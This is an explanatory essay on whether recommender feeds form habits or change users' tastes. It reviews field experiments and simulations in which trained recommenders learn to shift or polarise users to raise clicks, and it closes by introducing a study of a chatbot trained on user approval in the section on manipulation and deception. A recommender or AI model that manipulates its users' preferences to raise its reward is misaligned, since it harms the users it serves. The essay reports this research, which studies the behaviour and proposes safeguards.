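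So the line between habit and changed preference depends partly on how we choose to describe the change. A preference, meaning a considered ranking, can change even if Stigler and Becker are right that underlying tastes are stable. If the feed's videos taught the woman the skill that led her to rank cooking above her novel, they induced a preference shift.

The descriptions still differ in ways researchers can test. In economists' models, habits fade without use, and a habit of opening one app need not affect what a person chooses elsewhere. If she keeps her interest through a year without the app, reads about it elsewhere and approves of having it, calling it a habit explains little.

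### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

In the three models, one day can affect the next only by changing the user. In practice, the software changes too, because it learns from what users do. An experiment by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, suggests that researchers could easily mistake what the software has learned for a change in the user.

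The experiment took place on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. The campaign therefore changed at most one video per person, and a typical user sees about 400 a day.

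Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher.

The difference outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks. Late-night use was 6.9% higher in the first week afterwards and still 3.6% higher in the eighth.

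These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. If the whole effect came from those who saw one because of the campaign, their late-night use that week rose by about 93% of the control group's average. They were on the app after 1 a.m., so they probably already used it at night more than average. The rise would therefore be smaller relative to their own usual use, though still remarkable for one short clip.

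In a usage log, this would look like habit formation, with a sudden rise followed by a slow decline. Luo and colleagues instead propose that the campaign taught the software something about its users. In their model, the software has an estimate, m₀, of how much a user likes celebrity content, and the user's true liking is θ. New data move the estimate, on average, to

m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Changing the recommendations has a cost, so the platform does it only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

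Suppose θ, the user's liking for celebrities, is 0.6, the software's estimate of it is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1. The software rarely shows this user any celebrities, so it learns little from ordinary data. With ω at 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.24 and the feed stays the same. If a boosted clip and the user's response to it raise ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.4, the feed changes and the user watches more, even though their liking is still 0.6.

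Luo and colleagues support this explanation with changes in the feed. Among 38 video categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in its fans' feeds tended to gain a larger share of recommendations. The share of games rose by almost 4% relative to its previous level and that of anime by more than 2%, while the shares of books, cars and news fell. Most of these shifts lasted through the following eight weeks.

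Luo and colleagues also tested whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content. If so, users should have become especially likely to watch related videos when the software offered them. Users did watch a larger share of what they were offered in almost every category, but the increase was not significantly greater in categories close to celebrity content. The researchers take this broad increase as a sign that the software had also become better at choosing videos within each category. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, hardly changed. This counts against the idea that the clips had made people more attached to the platform, though the researchers can't fully exclude it.

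They reject habit as the main explanation because they would expect a habit to repeat people's existing viewing patterns, not reshape their feeds. That argument is less convincing, because better recommendations could have kept people up during the campaign week, and a week of late nights could then have started a habit. A habit stock would also produce a slowly fading effect. The feed itself could have changed because the treated group was awake more often at 3 a.m., when people may tend to watch games and anime.

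Researchers could test this by restoring the software's pre-campaign model for a random half of the treated users when the campaign ended. If late-night use immediately fell for that half but not for the others, the software's learning would explain the lasting effect. If use stayed high in both halves, something in the users would have changed. Without such a comparison, a lasting rise in use after a temporary push is weak evidence of a changed preference, or even of a habit.

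### Users who train their feeds

A user's behaviour can also change because of what she believes about the software. Someone who likes a cooking video may skip it because she fears that watching it will fill her feed with cooking videos, and in the log the skip will look like a loss of interest.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt their behaviour in this way. They built a music player and analysed data from 657 people, who each used it for two five-minute sessions. The songs were random, so participants could not influence what played next. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average, and the second rated 6.4.

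The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. On average, these people rated 3.6 more songs than the rest and skipped three more within the first five seconds. They also spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the software faster, much as far-sighted users should under Shirali's theory.

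Participants who expected recommendations rated more songs, possibly only because the instructions mentioned ratings. They also made more use of controls that nobody had mentioned, such as pausing and jumping ahead within a song. Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the experimenters can't explain the extra use of those controls.

The experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is on real platforms, where people have to guess how the software works. In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing something similar in everyday life. That figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers, and its counts varied widely between runs. One participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Another reported leaving the room while YouTube played videos so that the software couldn't work out their tastes.

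This makes engagement harder to interpret, even when a company runs a randomised test. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new ranking that attracts more likes. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may like them less and press the button more often to correct the algorithm. Likes or skips can also change after a rumour about how the algorithm works, even if nobody's tastes have changed.

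Strategic behaviour also affects the withdrawal test. A woman who returns after two days away may skip through dozens of videos to reset her feed, which would make her first sessions a poor measure of how much she wants to watch. Her choices away from the feed are more informative if she believes they won't affect her recommendations. Several participants in the music study said they used private browsing to look at things without affecting what they would see later.

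## Do feeds form habits, and does personalised ranking add to them?

If using social media forms a habit, people who cut down for a few weeks should still use it less once their reason for cutting down is gone. Three economists tested this in 2020 by paying people to spend less time on their phones. They also offered some people a lock like the one in the cooking-video example. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that use today raises use next month, but it didn't change how anyone's feed ranked posts. To see how much the recommender contributes, other researchers have asked people to switch off personalisation.

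### Paying people to cut down

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their screen time. The researchers studied their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39% of the control group's average. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day than the control group in the first three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

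We would expect this gradual return if past use had built up a stock of habit, but not if a fixed impulse drove use. Habit may not fully explain it, since some participants might have deleted an app or come back to a less interesting feed.

The researchers told people about the bonus three weeks before it began, which let them test whether users look ahead. Becker and Murphy's theory implies that people with a habit would start cutting down at once. Participants' response was only 12% of what the model predicts for fully forward-looking users, and may have been zero. Yet when asked to forecast their use after the bonus, participants correctly predicted that it would stay lower. They seem to have known that use is habit-forming but not to have taken this into account when using their phones.

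### Offering people a limit

The researchers used another random draw to decide who could set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit once they reached it. The researchers encouraged people to choose limits that matched their ideal screen time, but didn't pay them to set any. Even so, 78% set limits that restricted their use, and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, people who could set limits used the six apps for 22 minutes less a day than those who couldn't, a reduction of 16%.

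Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks, as the exploited-impulse view would predict. People also seemed to underestimate the problem slightly. The control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, by about six minutes a day on average, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent totals.

### From 22 minutes to 31% of use

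Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure comes from a model that combines the results of their experiment's two treatments. No group in the experiment cut its use by that much because of limits.

The researchers first assume that the limits remove self-control problems entirely. They consider this conservative, since a limit may leave some temptation in place. Under this assumption, if there were no habit, temptation would account for the 22 minutes by which the limits reduced use.

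The model then adds the effect of habit, which the bonus reveals. A cut of 56 minutes in one three-week period led to a cut of 19 minutes in the next, or 34% as much, and 12 minutes in the one after, or 21% as much. Suppose these after-effects keep shrinking at the same rate. Someone who stopped giving in to temptation for good would save 22 minutes a day directly, and would also benefit from the after-effects of all the earlier periods:

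22 × (1 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.09 + …) ≈ 22 × 1.9 ≈ 42 minutes

This rough calculation gives most of the published figure of 48 minutes. The full model behind that figure also estimates how much attention people pay to habit and how well they foresee their lapses.

If habit amplifies the effect of limits, the reduction should have grown as old habits faded. By the same arithmetic, it would have gone from 22 minutes to about 37 by the fourth three-week period. In the experiment, it shrank slightly instead. Allcott and colleagues attribute the decline to some loss of motivation, which could have hidden a growing effect of habit. The experiment directly shows only that limits reduced use by 22 minutes. The remaining 26 minutes depend on the model, including its assumptions that the habit stock decays at a constant rate and that demand is linear. The researchers report that other assumptions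 mostly produce larger estimates.

People also differ widely from the average. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction* (2026), the same three economists report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. When the experiment began, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

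### How far the 2020 results reach

The brief, published in June 2026, lists several reasons for caution. The experiment ran before short videos had spread across the major platforms, and the researchers suspect that feeds of these videos are among the most engaging features of social media. It also ran early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when screen time was unusually high, although the effects stayed fairly stable as the pandemic developed.

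Participants were volunteers, so they may have been unusually keen to cut down. Adjusting the sample to match the demographics of the US population raises the estimate but can't correct for a difference in motivation. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, so a limit feature hidden in a phone's settings would probably have had less effect.

The experiment included no children or teenagers, who are at the centre of the public debate. The participants' average age was 34, and results were similar for those under 30.

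Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the consumer surplus from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. They don't claim that people would be better off without social media. People in the bonus group reported slightly better well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, but their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

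The choice of apps also limits what the experiment can show about ranking. Someone who spends less time on Snapchat may be sending fewer messages to friends, and a web browser has no feed of its own. The experiment shows that the apps as a group are habit-forming for many adults, but the habit could come from the recommender, from friends' replies or from always having a phone within reach.

### A week or two without personalisation

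TikTok has let European users switch off personalisation since 2023, but almost all of them keep it on, according to the Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys in *EU wil TikTok-algoritme aanpassen om schadelijke herhaling*. Researchers can use this option to change the ranking while leaving infinite scroll, autoplay and the rest of the app unchanged.

In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter of the University of Amsterdam followed 88 TikTok users for two weeks. Participants used their normal feed in the first week and a less personalised one in the second. They answered a survey every day and sent in screenshots of their usage records. In the second week they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They felt more in control of their use but enjoyed it less.

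Everyone went through the two weeks in the same order, so no group kept its normal feed in the second week. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, for instance if people watched less after a week of recording their use.

Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, report a larger experiment with 612 people in the European Union. One group used TikTok as normal, while the other turned off personalisation for two weeks. Turning it off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. People also felt that the software responded less to their preferences. A conference abstract, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), appears to describe the same study.

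The abstract, written while the experiment was still running, gives the number of participants as 700. If the 612 are those who finished, the results could make the change look easier than it is, because people who find the unpersonalised feed unbearable are more likely to leave the study or switch personalisation back on.

These results show that personalisation contributes to use while it is on, as defenders of every view would expect. On the exploited-impulse view, people find the general feed easier to stop watching because it is less moreish, while on the demand view they watch less because it contains fewer videos they want. The Amsterdam participants reported more control and less enjoyment, which supports both interpretations. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, personalisation may make videos both more moreish and more valuable.

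HCC, a Dutch computer users' association, reports in *Notificaties uitzetten helpt niet tegen smartphoneverslaving* that nearly 90% of participants in Dekker's research on TikTok wanted their personalised feed back because the app was much less fun without it. Someone with a self-control problem could make the same choice. The alternative was a dull feed, and many participants might have preferred a good feed that was easier to leave.

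HCC also describes a week in which participants turned off all notifications. They still picked up their phones about 85 times a day and used them for around five hours, much as before, and many felt more strongly that they were missing something. The result suggests that by this stage other cues, or the apps themselves, were enough to keep people coming back without notifications.

To test whether personalised ranking has built a habit, researchers also need to measure how quickly use recovers when the old feed returns. The Amsterdam study ended with the week on the less personalised feed, so it can't show this.

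### The Douyin puzzle

Economists at Peking University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison did follow people afterwards, on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Their registered plan was to assign about 75 people to each of three groups for four weeks (Gao 2022, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*). The control group would use Douyin as usual. The no-personalisation group would log out so that the recommender could no longer use their histories, but could still watch as guests. The no-usage group would stay off Douyin.

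*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, which probably describes this trial, reports that after the four weeks, people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin significantly less than the control group. Surprisingly, people who had stopped using Douyin completely showed no significant change.

A simple habit-stock model predicts the reverse, with a larger after-effect from staying away than from using a duller feed. The woman whose daily viewing is 30 minutes plus half her habit stock normally watches for 60 minutes. After four weeks away, her stock is close to zero, so she watches for about 30 minutes on her first day back. If she instead spends the four weeks with a duller feed, which she watches for 20 minutes plus half her stock, her viewing and her stock both settle at 40 minutes. On her first day back with the old feed, she then watches for 30 + 20 = 50 minutes.

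The puzzle may arise because the groups are small. Suppose daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. With 75 people in each group, a difference from the control group would have to be about 19 minutes to reach significance in a simple comparison. If one treated group were 21 minutes below the control group and the other 17 minutes below, only the first difference would be significant, although the two treated groups would differ by only 4 minutes. Adjusting for each person's earlier use would make the comparison more precise, but the same thing could still happen.

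How the researchers measured use could also affect the results. They planned to collect screen-time records and to observe whether people's accounts were active. If someone got used to watching as a guest and kept doing so after the experiment, their account would look inactive, but their screen-time records would still show the viewing.

If the difference is real, reward learning could explain it. In the model behind the slot-machine comparison, people revise what they expect from an action only when they take it. People who kept opening Douyin and found duller videos would learn to expect less from it, while those who stayed away would come back with their old expectations. The no-personalisation group did report a more negative attitude towards Douyin and better efficiency at work or study, while the no-usage group reported worse mental health. If this explanation is right, the after-effect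 should not last, because people would learn to expect good videos again once their feed was personalised.

The people who stayed off Douyin might also have moved to another short-video app and kept the habit going there. The recommender is less likely to explain the difference, because both treated groups had accounts that went unused for four weeks, leaving it with out-of-date information about their owners.

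The team has since run a larger version, planned for 250 people in each group, which Gao (2025) registered in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*. With the same standard deviation, groups of that size would lower the threshold for significance from 19 minutes to about 11. Under the plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, a program checks participants' online status eight times a day. After four weeks of treatment, the researchers monitor everyone for four more. They also record time on other short-video apps and ask participants whether the recommendations became less engaging after the first month. The answers should help separate changes in the user from changes in the software. The registry lists no results yet.

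Logging out is still a crude way to remove personalisation, because guests presumably also stop seeing the accounts they follow. Douyin has a setting that switches off only the personalised recommendations. In *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) plan to tell a randomly chosen subset of 1,200 users that this setting can help against overuse. They will then track how long people spend on the app and ask those who switch personalisation back on why they did so.

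### New users and usage logs

All these experiments studied people who already used the apps. *Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse* examines what happens when people start. It follows 1,764 people in a representative panel of American mobile users, comparing those who took up TikTok with those who took up Instagram or Facebook before either offered short videos. Taking up TikTok raised total time on the phone by up to 17% and shortened the average time away from it by 20%. The total covers all phone use, so the increase can't be only time shifted from one app to another.

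The number of daily sessions did not change consistently, which suggests that people mainly stayed longer once they had picked up the phone. This resembles the effect of autoplay on Netflix. It fits the exploited-impulse view better than the designed-habit view, under which people would be expected to check their phones more often. The increases were larger among people who had previously used their phones less, and they were significant only in the daytime.

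But people chose which app to install. Someone who takes up TikTok during a month with a lot of spare time may use their phone more because of the spare time. TikTok also differed from its rivals in several ways, including short videos, more recommended videos from strangers and a feed that adapted quickly, so the comparison can't show that any one of them caused the rise.

Platforms' logs cover far more people than any of these studies, and researchers can fit an economic model of addiction to them. But as with the Netflix logs, one week's use can resemble the next without causing it. A two-week exam period lowers a student's viewing in both weeks. The payments in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues gave people a reason to cut down that was unrelated to their tastes or to what else was happening that week, and the payments ended on a known date. Logs rarely include such an outside change,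 unless an outage keeps everyone off an app. Researchers who fit a model to logs could also mistake the software's learning for habit, as the sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests.

Logs also record how long people watch, but often not whether it harms them. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) combined surveys of TikTok users with records of their activity on the app. It concluded that addicted users are rather difficult to identify from their usage alone. Diagnosis depends on harm, such as lost sleep or trouble at work, and a person can watch for three hours a day without either.

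### The experiment still missing

Nobody has yet published a full account of an experiment that gives new users either a personalised or an unpersonalised feed and measures the habits they form. *(Dis)engagement by design* (2026), Dekker's doctoral dissertation, comes closest, with field experiments on notifications and personalisation. She concludes that personalisation strongly helps sustain established habits, but that early habit formation seems less sensitive to it. The university has embargoed the chapter on habit formation until May 2028, so the size and duration of these effects are not yet public.

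If her conclusion holds, people may form the habit of opening an app even without personalised recommendations, because it is convenient, their friends use it and it always has something new. Personalisation would then help to keep the habit going by making the visits worthwhile.

A decisive experiment would randomly assign people who had never used such an app to either a personalised or an unpersonalised feed for several months. It would then give everyone a new account with the same feed, so that the software had equally little data on each of them. If the people who had started with personalisation kept using the app more for weeks, that would show a lasting change in the users. If the gap closed on the first day, personalisation would have raised use only while it was on.

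Even a lasting gap would not show whether an hour of personalised videos is more habit-forming than an hour of general ones. Personalised feeds make people watch more, and more watching could build a stronger habit whatever the videos are. To find out, the researchers would have to hold viewing time equal, perhaps by capping some people in both groups at 30 minutes a day.

Outside researchers would struggle to run this at the necessary scale because they can't control the ranking or see what the software has learned. The Hamilton Project, the research programme that published the 2026 brief, calls for access to platforms' data because regulators can't yet distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones.

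## What simulations show about optimizers that change their users

Simulations let researchers test, without real users, whether a training process can find recommendations that raise later engagement by changing people. They write a program that simulates a user, with rules for what the user clicks on and how their tastes respond to the feed, and train a recommender on it. They can read the simulated user's tastes at any moment and rerun the same user with a different recommender. But they have to decide in advance how tastes change, and the results depend on that decision.

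### A prediction task with a shortcut

Krueger and colleagues started with a task simple enough that any learner with an incentive to change its own data should be able to do so. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers, with the goal of minimising squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each in any single round is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

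Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. The higher prediction resembles a recommendation that loses a little engagement now but makes the user easier to predict later.

An ordinary learner adjusts its predictions to reduce the error of the current round. This pulls the second prediction back towards zero, because a high prediction only helps in the next round. In the experiments, such learners almost never took the shortcut. The researchers then added population-based training, which regularly compares the learners and keeps copies of the best. A learner whose second prediction is above 0.5 gets an easy first number to predict in the next round, so it tends to do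 well in the comparison and get copied. With large groups and frequent comparisons, the learners often ended up taking the shortcut, even though they were still minimising the same error.

The same thing happened in a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's score by a full point. The researchers set the learners to value only the current round, so defecting was their best move. Ordinary learners defected, but under population-based training many learned to cooperate.

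The learners cooperated even when copies were compared after every round, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the procedure was also picking up a correlation: a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and is now receiving the reward for it. They tested this with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the reward from each action, and used no selection among copies. Although the learner was set to maximize only the current round's reward, it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. The researchers had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, and without them the learner always came to defect. Still, these experiments suggest that training a learner only on immediate reward can produce behaviour that increases later rewards.

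Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If one learner accepts a larger error now to make the next round easier, a different learner gets the benefit, because the two have changed places by then. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, except in small groups with a comparison after every round, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

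### A simulated news site

The researchers then built a crude model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers become more likely to come back if the top article interests them and less likely if it doesn't. Seeing a type of article at the top also increases their interest in that type and reduces their interest in the others.

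The researchers wrote the rules of the simulated site so that every recommender changes its audience. They then tested whether population-based training would make the change larger, and it did. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, and their readers' interests moved earlier and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps a single type typically made up almost the whole audience.

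Some of this change might have come from better recommenders having more influence, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training, and below that it produced less. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

Context swapping made no noticeable difference to how much the news site's audience changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning in ordinary recommenders. The audiences of the site's copies became less alike over time, so a recommender that had adapted to sports fans might next have to serve people interested only in politics. Real groups of users differ too, so this failure is probably a better guide to how context swapping would work on a real platform than its success in the simpler tests.

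### Polarising first and collecting clicks later

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender over a long horizon, with simulated users who could become more polarised, whereas the learners on the news site were built only to predict the next click. The recommender shows 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives one point per click. Its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

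Each user has a set probability of clicking on posts from each source. A strongly left-wing user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for a centrist or right-wing one. For a moderately left-wing user, the chances are 30% for left-wing posts, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist has a 40% chance of clicking on a centrist post and a 20% chance for any other. Whenever a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on their own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 75%. The researchers based this rule on evidence that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more partisan.

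The software learned a policy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session showing mostly left-wing and centrist posts to find out their leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist, whom it could not polarise, centrist posts. The same phases appeared with users who were not included in training, including one who clicked on 50% of left-wing posts and 5% of all others.

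Showing right-wing posts first can increase the total number of clicks from the strongly left-wing user. If the factor is always 1.1 and the user sees only left-wing posts, the software can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, the chance of a click on a left-wing post rises to the 75% ceiling, and the expected total is 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks. With a factor of 1.02, the software does best by never showing a right-wing post, because the later gain is smaller than the initial loss of clicks. Showing right-wing posts first becomes the better strategy at a factor of about 1.026, so whether the software polarises this user depends on a number that the researchers had to choose.

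For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a simple recommender that picks its first ten posts at random and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It got about as many clicks as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy even though another policy got nearly as many clicks. But the simple recommender also polarises partisan users, though less and unintentionally, because about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender would get as many clicks if it left users unchanged.

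The simulation also used a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy for a problem this small. The large neural networks that companies use have no such guarantee, and might not find a policy that requires giving up clicks for a quarter of the session.

### Moving users around a circle

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, tastes and items are directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose taste points the same way, 0 if it lies at a right angle and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users start with tastes near 130° and choose from the items the recommender offers. Their choices are partly random, but less so when their tastes are near 80°, and much less so near 270°. Less random choices produce more engagement, so the recommender can increase engagement by moving users' tastes towards either point, with the largest gain at 270°.

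The simulated users' tastes change according to an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be convenient. The users assume that their next feed will look like the most common items in the current one. If a feed is full of items near 270°, they therefore expect a taste for such items to be convenient, and their tastes shift that way.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximize engagement over a long horizon. They measured engagement by users' tastes at the moment of choice, then calculated how much the users would have valued the same items with their original tastes.

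| Training | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. Both can be true because an item at 270° is worth 1 to someone whose taste has moved there, but −0.77 to someone whose taste is still at 130°. The myopic recommender also pushed users in this direction, but less strongly, even though it wasn't rewarded for doing so.

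Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, and that real settings may differ. They put the most profitable tastes far from where users began. If users had started at 270°, the same training would presumably have kept them there.

### Safe shifts and penalised training

Designers can't tell from engagement alone that these users' tastes have moved. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that designers list "safe shifts", or preference changes they have reason to trust, and investigate any recommender whose users' preferences end up far from those shifts. The approach is deliberately cautious. A shift outside the list isn't necessarily bad, because nobody can write down every harmless way a person might change.

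They use two standards: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the recommender showed items at random, which they treat as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Under a random feed, the simulated users drift from 130° mostly towards 80°. This result doesn't show whether a random feed is the right moral standard.

In penalised training, the recommender maximises the sum of the three quantities in the table, weighted equally. The penalised long-horizon recommender chose items that suited users' initial tastes even better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28). This high score is unsurprising because the recommender was trained partly on that measure. The effect on engagement is more informative. Engagement was 30% lower than without the penalty and about 8% lower than with the ordinary myopic recommender, which is a large loss for a company that judges its ranking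 changes by engagement.

A real company also can't observe its users' tastes. To test whether the method could work without this information, the researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, in which simulated users responded to a mixture of older recommenders. They trained a neural network on most of these histories to infer users' tastes from what they were offered and what they chose. They then trained a penalised recommender on the network's imitation of the users. When tested on the original simulated users, this recommender scored 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 by initial tastes, close to the scores of a recommender trained on those users directly.

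The researchers made the network's task easier by giving it the rule that links tastes to choices. A company would have to guess that rule, although the network still worked with a moderately wrong version. The histories also contained many random or nearly random feeds, and a platform's own logs may contain few of these.

A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would limit how much a system can shift users' preferences, both at any one time and in total over a period, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy. When designers can't observe preferences, it suggests comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. Designers would still need a reliable model of how people change, because they can't observe the same person under both policies.

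### Drift that nobody rewards

The myopic recommender in the last simulation changed its users but gained nothing from it later. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) focuses on this kind of drift. Its simulated user has a level of interest in each of 100 items, sees five at a time, and is more likely to click on items that interest them more. Clicking on an item shifts the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it shifts that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. When clicks increase interest, strong interests tend to grow and weak ones to shrink.

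The researchers compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Two have perfect information about the user. The myopic one shows the five items that interest the user most now, while the far-sighted one shows the five for which clicks raise interest fastest, which maximises long-run clicks. Two others learn from clicks and use some of their recommendations to explore. The fifth picks items at random.

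The far-sighted recommender changed the user's interests fastest by far, followed by the myopic one, the two that explore, and finally the random one. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to about five items. In this model, a long horizon speeds up the change in interests, but myopic and even random recommenders also cause some.

Better prediction can make the drift worse, since an accurate recommender keeps showing the items whose appeal is growing. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous exploration and a constant supply of new items, so that no item appears often enough for the user's interest in it to grow unchecked. One of the exploring recommenders stopped the drift only when new items arrived as fast as the user saw them, and the two recommenders with perfect information never stopped it. Platforms do receive many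 new videos, but the researchers allow an "item" to be a whole category. If a person's interest attaches to cooking rather than to a particular video, adding new cooking videos won't prevent the drift.

This model also assumes its most important feature, that reactions to an item reinforce themselves. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that such theories implausibly predict unlimited interest in one kind of content. Jiang and colleagues' proofs also cover interests with upper and lower limits, which drift towards those limits. But Curmei and colleagues also complain more broadly that researchers invent rules for simulated users without asking what psychologists know about how people change. They wrote three rules based on well-known psychological effects and ran each with several recommenders.

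| Effect | How taste changes | Result when the recommender always shows its best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Moves towards whatever the user sees | Settles on a single item |
| Operant conditioning | Moves towards pleasant surprises and away from disappointments | Builds up, collapses into boredom and starts again |
| Hedonic adaptation | Returns to a fixed baseline | Returns to the baseline |

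Under mere exposure, each item closes a fixed share of the gap between the user's taste and what the item offers. If the share is a tenth, seven similar videos close about half the gap. Most evidence for such an effect comes from outside feeds. In one experiment, each additional viewing of a product design raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to the design's unfamiliarity. There is also evidence of the opposite effect. In another experiment, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in.

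These effects may all operate at once, and nobody knows their relative strength on a feed. Curmei and colleagues did not test their rules on real platform data. They know of no psychological evidence for the cycles of enthusiasm and boredom that their operant-conditioning rule produces, and suggest the rule may need changing. They also criticise the simulation by Carroll and colleagues for borrowing an economic theory of taste without discussing whether it applies to recommenders.

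Their most useful result for a platform comes from a recommender they designed to show only items in the direction the user's taste has recently been moving, so it keeps pushing the user further that way. With users who follow the mere-exposure rule, it produced more engagement and more varied viewing than a standard recommender that is optimal when tastes are fixed. A company that monitored only engagement and variety would see both improve while the recommender changed its users' tastes. So the finding that TikTok users' main interests keep changing from day to day doesn't rule out that the feed is changing their tastes.

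Most such models also assume that people passively absorb what they see. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) instead model users who know they are being influenced and can respond by consuming less of what the system recommends. They prove that such users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still getting some value from the platform. Some people skip videos they like so that their feeds don't fill up with them, which suggests that some real users do react, though they may be protecting their feeds more than their opinions.

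### Chatbots trained on users' approval

All these simulations model users with a few lines of arithmetic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead used language models to simulate users. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on these simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike a recommender, which selects existing items, a chatbot writes its own replies, but both can be trained on users' reactions.

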